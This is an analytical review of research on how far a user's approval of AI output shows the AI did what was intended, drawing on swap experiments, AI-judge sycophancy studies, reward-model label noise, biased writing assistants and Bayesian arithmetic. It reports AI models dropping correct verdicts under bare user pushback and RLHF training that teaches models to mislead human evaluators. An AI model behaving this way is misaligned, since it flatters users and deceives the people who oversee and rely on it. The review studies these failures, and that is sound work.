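Many of these pairs were close, and a judge that switches between two nearly equal responses when a user disagrees may lose little accuracy. But a judge that gives in nine times out of ten to a user who offers no argument is of little use as an independent check on that user.

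Wu also reports that models were more likely to accept a false claim when their original preference was weak. However, Wu used a poor measure of strength, counting a preference as strong if it agreed with the dataset's label and weak if it did not. These labels are unreliable, and a model could strongly prefer a response that an earlier annotator rejected.

The 15 models all date from 2024 or 2025, and several were small or inexpensive even then. Newer results vary much more between models. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked 11 models whether the actions in 240 short accounts were morally wrong. They then compared the models' replies when the user pushed back with their replies in an otherwise identical conversation without pushback. Across all tests of its usual answers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict in only 2 of 24,000 replies.

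This table gives the effect of two kinds of pushback on four of the other models, in percentage points above the rate at which they changed their answers anyway:

| Model | User is fairly confident of the opposite verdict | User says the answer doesn't seem right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | About 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |

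Wu's test used only one form of disagreement, an opinion combined with a request to reconsider. The table suggests that a different wording could have produced quite different results. Wu's material may also have made the models easier to sway. Most of the moral questions were ones a model answered the same way every time. On questions where a model's answers varied, the effect of both kinds of pushback was nearly 40 points larger. For Claude Sonnet 5, an opposing opinion added about 92 points on the ten questions where its answers were most divided. If Wu's pairs were mostly close calls, the 91.4% may partly reflect how hard it was to choose between them.

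*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, deals with judging tasks more directly. It covers nine models, all newer than most of Wu's. A single challenge led GPT-5 to change its verdict in 32% of cases on average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 7%. The researchers selected difficult cases, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Where the correct answer was known, models that changed their verdict were more likely to move away from it than towards it.

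Earlier AI judges tended to favour a response because of where it appeared, much as the shoppers favoured the rightmost stockings. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), this bias has almost disappeared from judges released in 2026.

Huang and Zhang did something similar to Wu's calm false claim, which none of these newer studies repeats. They replaced a model's answer with the opposite verdict and, without any pushback, asked for a final answer. Across all the moral questions, nine models returned to their usual verdict at 75% to 88% of the rate expected if they had ignored the planted answer. On questions where the models were less certain, this fell to 53% for a bare verdict and to 40% or less for one with reasons.

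Reasons in the conversation can therefore have opposite effects depending on whether the model gave them itself. In Wu's test, their own reasons helped some models reject a choice they had not made, whereas in Huang and Zhang's test, planted reasons made models more likely to stand by such a choice.

### From unreported swaps to wrong labels

The last part of Wu's paper tests how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on the Anthropic dataset after reversing the labels on a random share of the pairs. A good reward model scores the preferred response clearly higher than the rejected one. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved this margin in the smaller model, and reversing 32.6% halved it in the larger one. Both models were much smaller than the reward models companies usually use, which may tolerate more wrong labels.

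A developer might not notice the damage. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy at ranking pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to the same prompt. When half the labels had been reversed, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, even though the reward model's scores for them kept rising as the number of responses grew.

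In the human study, the website recorded each choice when the participant made it, before the swap. The participant who praised the wrong account of the morning star had already selected the other one as the label, and nothing they wrote on the next page changed it. The 91% therefore does not show, even alongside the results above, that annotators are supplying wrong labels without realising it.

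The labels in this experiment were not corrupted, whether or not silent participants had noticed the swap. Wu nevertheless argues that noticing makes no practical difference, because a company that collects only labels would receive the same corrupted signal either way. Wu acknowledges that ordinary annotation usually involves no written reasons, and that the two responses often stay on the screen. The experiment does not estimate how many real labels are wrong, so it cannot show where a real dataset would fall on the scale from 0% to 50%.

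Swaps could still affect later labels by changing what annotators prefer. The Lund group found that people who had accepted a swapped face often chose it when they saw the same pair again. Wu cites this work but did not ask participants to compare any pair a second time, so the experiment can't show whether swapped AI responses have the same effect.

Labels can also be reversed for reasons unrelated to annotators. Wu mentions a scoring error in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI responses. In nearly half of the examples, a different response scored highest after the correction. People found the error only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Wu's human study is good evidence that showing annotators their recorded choices and asking them to explain each one would miss a great many such errors.

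The annotator's choice is already on record when the swapped response appears, but the tenant approves the letter only after reading it. If a developer stores her "yes" as a label, there is no earlier choice to check it against. The human study is therefore more relevant to ratings people give after an AI has finished its work than to the comparisons it was designed to imitate.

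## Studies of people accepting AI text and answers as their own

The tenant asked an AI for a letter and adopted the words it supplied. Several studies look at similar cases, in which an AI offers text, ideas or answers and people decide what to do with them. These cases are closer to delegation than swaps are, but they usually lack the record of an earlier choice that makes a swap informative. Wu's annotators had picked a response before the wrong one appeared, whereas someone who accepts an AI's sentence has rarely written down what they were going to say.

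A comparison group can partly make up for this. If people who write with an AI take a certain position more often than similar people who write alone, the AI must have changed what some of them wrote. But the comparison can't show whose writing it changed, as with the shoppers and their stockings.

### Writing with a biased assistant

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side. Those who did were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to argue for the assistant's side, and significantly more likely to say they held that opinion themselves.

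The paragraphs alone are weak evidence, since a person in a hurry may accept a suggested sentence without caring what it says. The opinions are more informative because participants were speaking for themselves when they gave them.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* with two experiments on 2,582 people in total. As participants wrote, an AI assistant suggested continuations that leaned towards one side of an issue. The issues included standardised testing in education, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position.

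*Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. If that is right, the shift is an eighth of the scale's range. In the political study by Strandberg and colleagues, altering people's answers shifted their attitudes by about the same proportion a few minutes later, although the two studies measured attitudes differently.

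Most participants were unaware that the suggestions were biased or that they had been influenced. Their failure to see the bias may result partly from the persuasion rather than from inattention, because a person who has come to believe that felons should vote will probably find suggestions in favour of it reasonable.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also showed people the assistant's suggestions as static text, which influenced them less than the assistant did. They conclude that part of the assistant's influence comes from people working its views into their own writing. Similarly, in the political study, people who accepted a false answer moved further towards it if they also had to explain it. But Particle.news reports that attitudes shifted even when participants did not accept the assistant's suggested text, so just reading the suggestions must have had some effect too.

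Warning participants about the bias did not reduce its influence, whether the warning came before or after they wrote. The failure of the later warning is surprising because the effects in the swap experiments were weakest among people who had learned of the trick. One possible reason is that participants have little reason to favor a swapped face except the belief that they chose it, which they lose when they learn of the swap. A suggested sentence can contain an argument that people still find convincing, sometimes rightly, after learning that a biased program supplied it.

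### Remembering whose idea it was

Working with an AI can also leave people unsure which ideas were theirs. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people in Britain and the United States to suggest solutions to eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. Participants entered five ideas for each problem, using a few keywords per idea. They thought of the ideas themselves for half the problems and took them from a chatbot for the other half. Then they expanded every idea into a sentence, again either alone or with the chatbot.

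About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, without the original keywords and mixed with 20 sentences they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether the idea had been their own and whether they had written the sentence. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would involve remembering their earlier work.

The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often people correctly identified where an idea came from, and how confident they were on a scale from 0 to 100:

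| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 85 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 79 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 80 |

When people had written a sentence about one of the chatbot's ideas, they claimed the idea as their own about 62% of the time, so their accuracy was worse than chance. They were about as confident in these cases as in the others that involved the chatbot.

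People seem to have judged whose idea it was by the sentence in front of them. More than half mentioned using clues such as tone, grammar or length to decide what the AI had produced. Someone who recognises their own clumsy phrasing may reasonably infer that the thought was theirs too. Vanity does not explain the mistakes very well, because people also credited the chatbot with 36% of their own ideas when it had written the sentence.

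That inference is right whenever the idea and the sentence have the same source, so memory may explain less of the high scores in the table than it appears to. Zindulka and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates remembering from guessing. It suggests that people remembered an idea's source in only about 39% of the cases where they recognised the sentence.

This differs from the AI ghostwriter effect, in which people claim to have written text that an AI wrote. They may know that the AI wrote it. The participants in this experiment had no reputation to protect and were trying to answer correctly.

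If the tenant rewrites the AI's argument about the lease in her own words, she engages with it more than if she had sent it unchanged, but she may also be more likely to remember, a week later, that leading with the lease was her idea. Developers might take this kind of editing as a sign that a user has made a text their own. If they wait to ask the tenant whether the letter carried out her plan, she could sincerely say yes about a plan she got from the letter.

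The experiment does not show that this happens within minutes, when most users decide whether to accept a draft. It also tested memory for where an idea came from. The tenant could forget who first mentioned the lease and still remember clearly that she had wanted to write about her son.

### Adopting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied a case where it is much easier to tell that the AI has failed. They gave people seven questions from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, whose short problems each have a tempting wrong answer. A question of this kind might ask how much a scarf costs if a coat and the scarf cost £110 together and the coat costs £100 more than the scarf. Many people first think of £10, but the answer is £5.

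In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Participants typed their own final answers and could ignore the chatbot.

People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People who worked alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was accurate and 31.5% right when it was not. Both of these figures include questions on which they never opened it.

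The figure of 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot caused people to answer wrongly, because many would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points overall. If access had no effect on people who didn't open the chatbot, the whole drop came from the 52.8% of trials on which people opened it, and accuracy on those trials fell by about 27 points. So in roughly a third of the cases where people followed a wrong answer, they would probably have answered correctly on their own.

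Participants with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than those without it (77.0% versus 65.3%). Their confidence did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. In a later experiment that measured confidence in each answer separately, people were no less confident when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. However, they measured whether participants gave the AI's wrong answer, so a participant who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it persuasive would count as surrendering, as would one who just copied the number. The experiments show that people often adopted wrong answers, but not how carefully they considered them first.

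### Paying people to be right

In the third experiment, with 450 people recruited online, half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. The others received neither money nor feedback:

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answer after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed its correct answer after consulting it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
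| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Answered correctly without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The reward and feedback led people to reject more than twice as many wrong answers and to follow slightly more of the correct ones. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

The last two rows are less encouraging because reward and feedback improved people's answers even more when they had no chatbot. The gap between working alone and having a wrong chatbot available was about 12 percentage points without reward and feedback and about 19 with them. These gaps are imprecise because each person answered only one question without the chatbot, but there is no sign that reward and feedback removed the harm from having a wrong chatbot.

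Because everyone who received money also received feedback, the experiment can't show which helped. Feedback could have helped because someone who copies an answer and immediately sees that it is wrong learns that the chatbot makes mistakes, much as Marchant's students learned that the experimenter made them. In a separate experiment, giving people only 30 seconds per question lowered their accuracy but didn't make them noticeably more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers.

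A similar scheme would be hard to build for the tenant. A program can flag £10 as the wrong price for a scarf, but it can't flag a letter that differs from what the tenant meant unless it already has a record of what she meant.

### Correct answers and intended ones

These results can be read as direct evidence about intent fulfilment, though that reading may be mistaken. Participants presumably wanted correct answers, but they accepted wrong ones from the chatbot. In that sense, they endorsed output that didn't do what they wanted.

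They accepted it, though, because they did not know the correct answer. A chatbot could easily be better than they were at a problem about coats and scarves, so it made sense to give its answer some weight, and Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to an AI is not inherently irrational. The tenant has no such reason to defer on what she meant to say. The AI may be more reliable than she is on housing law, but she is the one who knows that she had her son in mind. If she is wrong about that, she has forgotten, failed to consult her memory or let the draft replace it, and better information about leases would not help.

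A single "yes" can express both kinds of acceptance. The tenant may notice that the letter begins with the lease but accept that opening because she thinks the AI must know what works on landlords.

This kind of trust may be sensible, but it makes approval a poor test of whether the AI followed instructions. The more competent an AI seems, the more readily its user may see a departure from the request as an improvement. A developer could first ask the user whether the letter is likely to work, and then ask whether it makes the point she wanted to make.

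The two also differ in who can check them. Any competent person can find the price of the scarf, so a researcher can catch a participant's mistake without knowing anything about the participant. The tenant may be the only person who can confirm what they intended, but their "yes" is in doubt.

### Code that nobody takes back

Companies often have to judge AI work by what people do with it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code. Colleagues normally review and approve it before it is merged into the product.

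By April 2026, active developers produced 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of all pull requests to AI. He and colleagues checked whether developers were just splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found that the typical pull request had grown. They also found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

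Someone could read this as thousands of endorsements a month with very few regrets. But how the company reviewed code had changed in the meantime:

| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person other than the author | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and that share stayed the same throughout. A merge is therefore often a silent endorsement by someone who may never have seen what the developer asked the AI to do.

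The merge rate also fell from 91% to 85%, so it was less flat than the description suggests. The share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%, an increase of about two-thirds. It is not clear that AI caused the drop, since pull requests labelled as AI-written merged about as often as others by the same developer in the same month.

Reverts are a more useful signal than merges because they come after people have had a chance to use the code. But like retrospective reports in a swap experiment, they depend on someone noticing a problem and thinking it worth raising. People also revert code because it causes trouble. Suppose a manager asks for a sales report that leaves out cancelled orders, and the AI's version also leaves out refunded orders. The report loads quickly and the totals look plausible, so nobody reverts it, and the company may use the wrong totals for years.

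When people notice a mistake of this kind, they may correct it with a new pull request and leave the old one in place. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with faults in new AI-written code. In the week or two after an AI-written pull request merged, its author was no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. This counts somewhat against the idea that the extra fixes were for faults in AI-written code, but they call the evidence suggestive because they could not see which files each change affected.

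A growing volume of work can also make the revert rate misleadingly low. If developers add thousands of small changes that nobody examines closely, the rate will fall even if important changes go wrong as often as before. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but more slowly than the number of pull requests.

He and colleagues make several of these points themselves and say that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They also found signs that human reviewers did more than simply approve AI code. After the company set its goal, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

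Their data did not include the company's issue tracker, where software teams typically describe a task before anyone starts on it. These descriptions are imperfect records of what somebody wanted, but they predate the code. An independent reader could check whether a sample of merged changes did what their descriptions requested. That would show how often people got what they originally wanted much more reliably than counting reverts does.

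### Recording the intention first

None of these studies recorded what a person wanted, showed them AI output that either matched it or didn't, and then asked whether it was what they had meant. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closest. In each of 300 trials, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could keep or change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of the trials in which the AI's answer differed from theirs, and in 0.3% of those in which it matched.

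Unlike the others, that experiment recorded participants' answers in advance and compared AI output that matched those answers with output that didn't. Its participants kept their original answer about two-thirds of the time when the AI disagreed, while Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of the wrong answers they consulted. People may defer less once they have committed to an answer. But this comparison is only weak evidence for that, because the tasks were very different and Shaw and Nave's participants chose when to consult the chatbot, probably often because they were stuck.

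The face study still doesn't show how people judge whether an AI has carried out their intentions. Participants were estimating something about the pictures, and one who switched from "sad" to "happy" may have decided that the AI could see them better. Participants also knew they were changing their answers, whereas the tenant might approve the AI's version without realising that it differs from hers.

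In an experiment on intentions, researchers could ask people to describe a letter they need to send and list the points they most want it to make. The researchers would put the list away, then give some participants a letter that follows the list and others an equally well-written letter that omits or plays down the most important point. All participants would then answer the same question as the tenant.

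Writing the list might make people more alert to a mismatch. To test this, the researchers could give a third group the flawed letter without asking for a list, and interview them about their aims only after they had answered. Those interviews would be less reliable, for the same reasons that the tenant's own account is hard to trust. But the first two groups would still show how often people say "yes" to a letter that does what they wanted and how often they say it to one that doesn't, and no existing study provides both figures.

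## A calculation of how much an endorsement shows

A developer who had both of those figures could calculate how much a "yes" from the tenant should raise the probability that her letter does what she intended. Suppose the developer puts that probability at 70% before hearing from her, perhaps because an earlier audit found that seven in ten similar letters did what was intended. The tenant then reads the letter and endorses it.

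Call a letter that fulfils her intent a match and one that doesn't a mismatch. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of a match once she has endorsed the letter (the upright bar means "given"):

P(match | endorse) = P(match) × P(endorse | match) ÷ P(endorse)

The formula for a mismatch has the same form and ends in the same term, P(endorse), which is the overall chance that she says yes. Dividing one formula by the other removes that term:

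P(match | endorse) ÷ P(mismatch | endorse) = [P(match) ÷ P(mismatch)] × [P(endorse | match) ÷ P(endorse | mismatch)]

The left-hand side is the odds of a match after the endorsement, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable her endorsement is if the letter is a match than if it is a mismatch.

If the tenant would have endorsed a mismatch almost as often as a match, the ratio of those two rates is close to 1, and her "yes" barely changes the odds. A 70% chance means odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33 to 1. Raising that to 95%, or 19 to 1, would take a ratio of about 8. Even a tenant who endorsed every match would then have to catch about seven in eight mismatches.

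### Ratios from the swap experiments

We can use swap experiments in place of the missing study if we treat a swapped trial as a mismatch, an unswapped trial as a match, and any response other than an objection as an endorsement. The results illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for any AI product.

In the first experiment by Marchant and colleagues, where students could click a button to say they had chosen the other face, the control group objected to 18% of swapped choices and 3.1% of unswapped ones. They therefore endorsed 82% of swapped choices and 96.9% of unswapped ones. Dividing 0.969 by 0.82 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.18. Multiplying the prior odds of 2.33 by 1.18 gives 2.76, so a "yes" raises the probability from 70% to 73%.

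Wu gives no rate of false objections, but the calculation can still set an upper limit by assuming that people endorsed every match. The same goes for the objections people made during the photograph experiment by Grassi and colleagues:

| Source of the rates | Endorsed matches | Endorsed mismatches | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a match, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchant and colleagues, control group | 96.9% | 82% | 1.18 | 73% |
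| Wu, AI responses | 100% (assumed) | 91% | At most 1.10 | At most 72% |
| Grassi and colleagues, photographs, objections at the time | 100% (assumed) | 43.6% | At most 2.3 | At most 84% |
| The same participants, asked afterwards to pick out the swaps | 96.7% | 15.6% | 6.2 | 94% |

The last two rows come from the same people looking at the same pictures. Saying nothing about a picture during the experiment was modest evidence that they had chosen it, but leaving it unmarked on the sheet afterwards was fairly strong evidence. This suggests that a developer who tells users some outputs are wrong and asks which ones could learn much more than one who waits for complaints.

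That advantage depends on people remembering what they wanted. In the face experiment by Grassi and colleagues, participants later marked 43.5% of the swapped pairs and 8.7% of the others, so the ratio for an unmarked pair is only 1.6, which raises a probability of 70% to 79%. Their silence at the time could have been stronger evidence, with a ratio of up to 2.5.

Some of the gap between the AI responses and the photographs comes from how the researchers counted objections. Grassi and colleagues counted an explanation as a report if it clearly and explicitly referred to the original picture, even without a complaint. Wu's stricter rule excluded the 69 reasons that described the participant's original choice. Counting all of these as reports would raise the total from 18 to 87, the maximum ratio to about 1.8 and the 70% to just over 80%. A total of 87 is probably too high, since some of the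 69 may not have been explicit enough for Grassi and colleagues' rule.

McLaughlin and Somerville saw something similar with financial choices. After participants missed a swap, 62% of the responses analysed kept to the original preference and 20% implied a significant change of preference. Reading a user's reasons alongside the output may therefore reveal mismatches even when the user says "yes". For example, if the tenant says she likes how the letter opens with her son, the developer can see that it doesn't. How useful this is depends on how often people also misdescribe letters that do match, which would need measuring separately.

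These ratios don't depend on the 70%. A developer who started at 95% would reach about 96% with the control group's ratio of 1.18. That developer would be right to believe that most endorsed letters were matches, but nearly all of the confidence would come from the audit rather than the tenants' approval.

### Why an objection shows more

An objection in the same control group was much more informative. Students were 5.8 times as likely to object after a swap as after an unswapped choice (18% divided by 3.1%). An objection therefore lowers a 70% chance of a match to about 29%.

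Imagine that 1,000 tenants each receive a letter, that 700 of the letters are matches, and that the tenants respond at the control group's rates:

| | Match | Mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant endorses the letter | 678 | 246 | 924 |
| Tenant objects | 22 | 54 | 76 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The developer sees an approval rate of 92%, although 30% of the letters failed to do what the tenants intended. Of the 924 endorsed letters, 73% did what the tenants intended, barely more than the 70% among all the letters. The share was only 29% among the 76 letters that drew an objection.

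The difference arises because people usually endorse, and rarely object, in both columns. Two large percentages, such as 97% and 82%, can't differ by much as a ratio, but two small ones, such as 3% and 18%, can. An endorsement is strong evidence of a match only if people catch most mismatches, whereas an objection can be strong evidence of a mismatch even if people miss most of them, as long as they seldom object to matches.

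The 5.8 is a rough figure because it rests on 13 objections to swaps and nine to unswapped choices. Anything from about 2.6 to 13 is plausible, even before allowing for each student contributing several trials. After an objection, the chance of a match could therefore be anywhere from about 15% to 48%. The figure for endorsements is much firmer, with a plausible range of 71% to 76%. Some of the nine false objections may also have come from students who had clicked on the wrong face and correctly said so.

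On these figures, one objection would cancel out between ten and eleven endorsements. A satisfaction score that weights a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down equally would badly understate the objections. Even this comparison overstates the weight of endorsements, because it treats them as independent evidence.

### Repeated endorsements by one person

Someone who lets one mismatch pass will often let the next one pass too, because of their disposition or their situation. A developer therefore can't treat endorsements as independent and multiply their likelihood ratios, which would make enough weak endorsements add up to strong evidence.

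Wu's 50 participants each faced four swaps, and they let 91% of the swaps pass. If every swap had had the same independent chance of drawing an objection, 69% of participants (0.91 to the fourth power), or about 34 people, would have let all four pass. In fact, 39 did, and the 18 objections came from only 11 people. If those objections had fallen at random across the 200 swaps, the chance of so few people making all of them would have been less than one in a thousand.

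People varied much more in the photograph experiment by Grassi and colleagues. Ten of the 41 participants objected to none of the eight swaps, and eight objected to all of them. If every participant had objected to each swap independently at the average rate, the expected number of people in these two groups combined would have been less than one.

Suppose an AI has either understood a user on all eight of her requests or misunderstood her on all eight, and the developer thinks there is a 70% chance that it understood. She endorses all eight outputs. About a quarter of the participants in the experiment let eight mismatches in a row go by, so the ratio for the whole series is at most about 4, and the developer's estimate should rise from 70% to no higher than about 91%. Raising the maximum ratio for a single endorsement to the eighth power would wrongly give more than 750 and make the developer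 almost certain.

Most of the ten people who never objected assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Someone who assumes this will endorse the eighth mismatch as readily as the first, so their later endorsements add no evidence. An endorsement from a user who has sent drafts back before is stronger evidence than one from a user who never has, but a user who never complains looks the same in the records as one whose letters have all been good.

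Asking the tenant several times about the same letter is even worse, because her first "yes" may have influenced the later ones. Endorsements from different people are closer to independent, but they can also share a cause. If a confident opening paragraph stops one reader from checking the rest of a letter, it may well stop others.

### From swaps to AI delegation

Delegating a letter to an AI differs from taking part in a swap experiment in ways that could raise or lower the likelihood ratio.

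Unlike people in the swap experiments, the tenant has no rejected option to recognise, so she should accept a mismatch more easily and her endorsement should be weaker evidence. If her typed request is still on the screen, she can compare the letter with it, which makes her endorsement stronger evidence. But she can only check the letter against what she typed, and "write to my landlord about the boiler" doesn't mention her son.

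She may also object to letters that are matches. In a swap experiment, a match was the item the participant had picked, so people had little reason to object to it. But the tenant could dislike the tone of a letter that makes exactly the points she asked for, or no longer want to make those points. This would make both endorsements and objections weaker evidence. If people objected to 15% of matches and 18% of mismatches, an endorsement would have a ratio of 1.04 and an objection a ratio of only 1.2.

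The size of the mismatch matters too. She would almost certainly notice a letter addressed to the wrong person, which differs more from what she asked for than one attractive face does from another, but she could more easily miss a change of emphasis. In the face experiment by Grassi and colleagues, participants were less likely to object when the two faces were about equally attractive, although a similar comparison made no measurable difference with the photographs. Her endorsement can therefore be good evidence that the letter has no large errors but poor evidence that it says exactly what she meant.

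An endorsement can therefore show less as a system improves. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 letters contain a blatant mismatch, which tenants catch 90% of the time, and another 200 contain a subtle one, which they catch 10% of the time. If tenants endorse all the matches, an endorsement raises the chance of a match from 70% to 79%. The developer then fixes every blatant mismatch, so that 800 letters are matches. An endorsement now raises the chance only from 80% to 82%.

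People who expect an AI to make mistakes should catch more of them, which would raise the ratio. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 200 people chose between faces and each saw eight swaps. Those given no warning missed 58% of the swaps, while those told to look for them missed 24%. With the warning, the maximum ratio rises from 1.7 to 4.2. The 70% becomes at most 80% without the warning and at most 91% with it. The real gain may be smaller, because people who are looking for errors may also object to more matches.

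Most AI users probably fall somewhere between these two groups. They know chatbots make mistakes, but nobody has told them that some of today's outputs are wrong and asked them to find which. A long run of good outputs may also make them less watchful. Vogel found that the later the first swap came, the less likely unwarned people were to notice it.

Marchant and colleagues suggest that a person's willingness to report a mismatch depends on the burden of reporting it as well as on how likely a mistake seems. Telling a chatbot about a mistake causes little embarrassment, so people should object more often than they would in a laboratory with an experimenter present. But the tenant still has to explain what is wrong, wait for another draft and read it, so she may not bother if the letter is nearly good enough.

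Higher stakes should make people check more carefully and so raise the ratio, but the evidence is mixed. McLaughlin and Somerville's 100 participants detected at most 37.2% of swaps in their financial choices, which would raise the 70% to at most 79%. The voucher in the photograph experiment had no measurable effect, but people who couldn't win it already rated their motivation at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 6.2 for those who could, so there was little room for improvement. Grassi and colleagues also suggest that money may not have the same effect as caring about the choice itself. A tenant with a cold child has reason to care about the choice itself, though she may also be in a hurry to send something.

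Long outputs lower the ratio, because an endorsement is no evidence about a passage the person did not read. The responses in Wu's experiment were 50 to 500 characters long, and a business plan or a large piece of code can be thousands of times longer. Suppose a manager would endorse every match and catch half the mismatches in a report if she read all of it. Her approval would then raise the 70% to 82%. If she reads only two-fifths of the report, and a mismatch is equally likely to be anywhere in it, she will catch one in five mismatches, and her approval will raise the 70% to only 74%.

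Finally, developers train many AI systems on human approval, which could teach them to produce mismatches that people endorse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that this training raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41% to 65% on one set of reading questions, while barely improving the model's accuracy. That increase lowers the maximum likelihood ratio for an endorsement from 2.4 to 1.5. Readers had three minutes to judge each answer against a passage that averaged about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), so they could not have read most passages closely. The model was small, and the readers were judging whether answers were correct, not whether they fulfilled anybody's intent. Wu also cites a 2026 paper by Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, for the claim that bias in people's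 preference judgements can make trained systems more sycophantic. If so, a likelihood ratio measured on one version of a system may be too high for the next, especially if the developer trained the new version on users' endorsements of the old one.

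## The argument that seeing the output reveals what one meant

The calculations so far require the tenant to have had an intention definite enough for each letter to either match or fail to match. But people often ask for things before they have worked out what they want. Someone who commissions a logo, for example, may know only that they will recognise the right one. If the tenant is in that position, she may find out what she meant when she says "yes", and it would be unfair to call her answer a mistake.

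Suppose she typed only "write to my landlord about the boiler". That leaves nearly everything open, including how long the letter should be and whether it should ask for money. She had pictured the part about her son, but she had probably never considered a rent cut, so the letter couldn't contradict any wish of hers on that point. When she reads the proposal and likes it, she may be discovering that she would have said yes if someone had asked her beforehand. Or she may be making up her mind for the first time, which she is entitled to do.

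Psychologists describe preferences of the second kind as constructed, an idea closely associated with the decision researcher Paul Slovic. As Wu summarises it, people form a preference when asked for it instead of retrieving a stable one they already hold. A person might have a settled liking for coffee over tea but no preference between two pension plans until an adviser asks them to choose. How the adviser asks can then affect the answer. Wu cites research in which simple changes to wording or display shifted the preferences of people judging AI responses.

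On this view, the tenant isn't wrong about herself, but that doesn't help the developer much. If her approval creates a preference, it can't also be a report of one she had when she typed the request.

### Standards that change as people read

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched people revise their standards while judging AI output. The nine participants were professionals who had built products with language models. A model had picked out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each name. Participants used a tool called EvalGen to list criteria for a good answer, mark answers as good or bad, and create automatic checks meant to agree with their marks.

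Participants needed criteria to mark the answers, but they worked out those criteria by marking. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad answer they had not anticipated. Some went back and changed earlier marks.

The best evidence for discovery concerns an instruction that told the model not to extract hashtags. One participant thought this meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model should leave Nike out altogether, but could spell out this rule only after marking several answers. Another wanted Nike on the list without the hash sign. Nobody had thought to ask about "#Nike" at the start, but if someone had, the first participant might well have given the same verdict.

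Other changes look more like giving in. Two participants first required every name to be a proper noun and marked down answers that broke this rule. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require only that most names be proper nouns. They may have realised that the original rule was needlessly strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. Shankar and colleagues compare criteria drift to teachers updating a marking scheme to reflect common errors, which a teacher can do for either reason.

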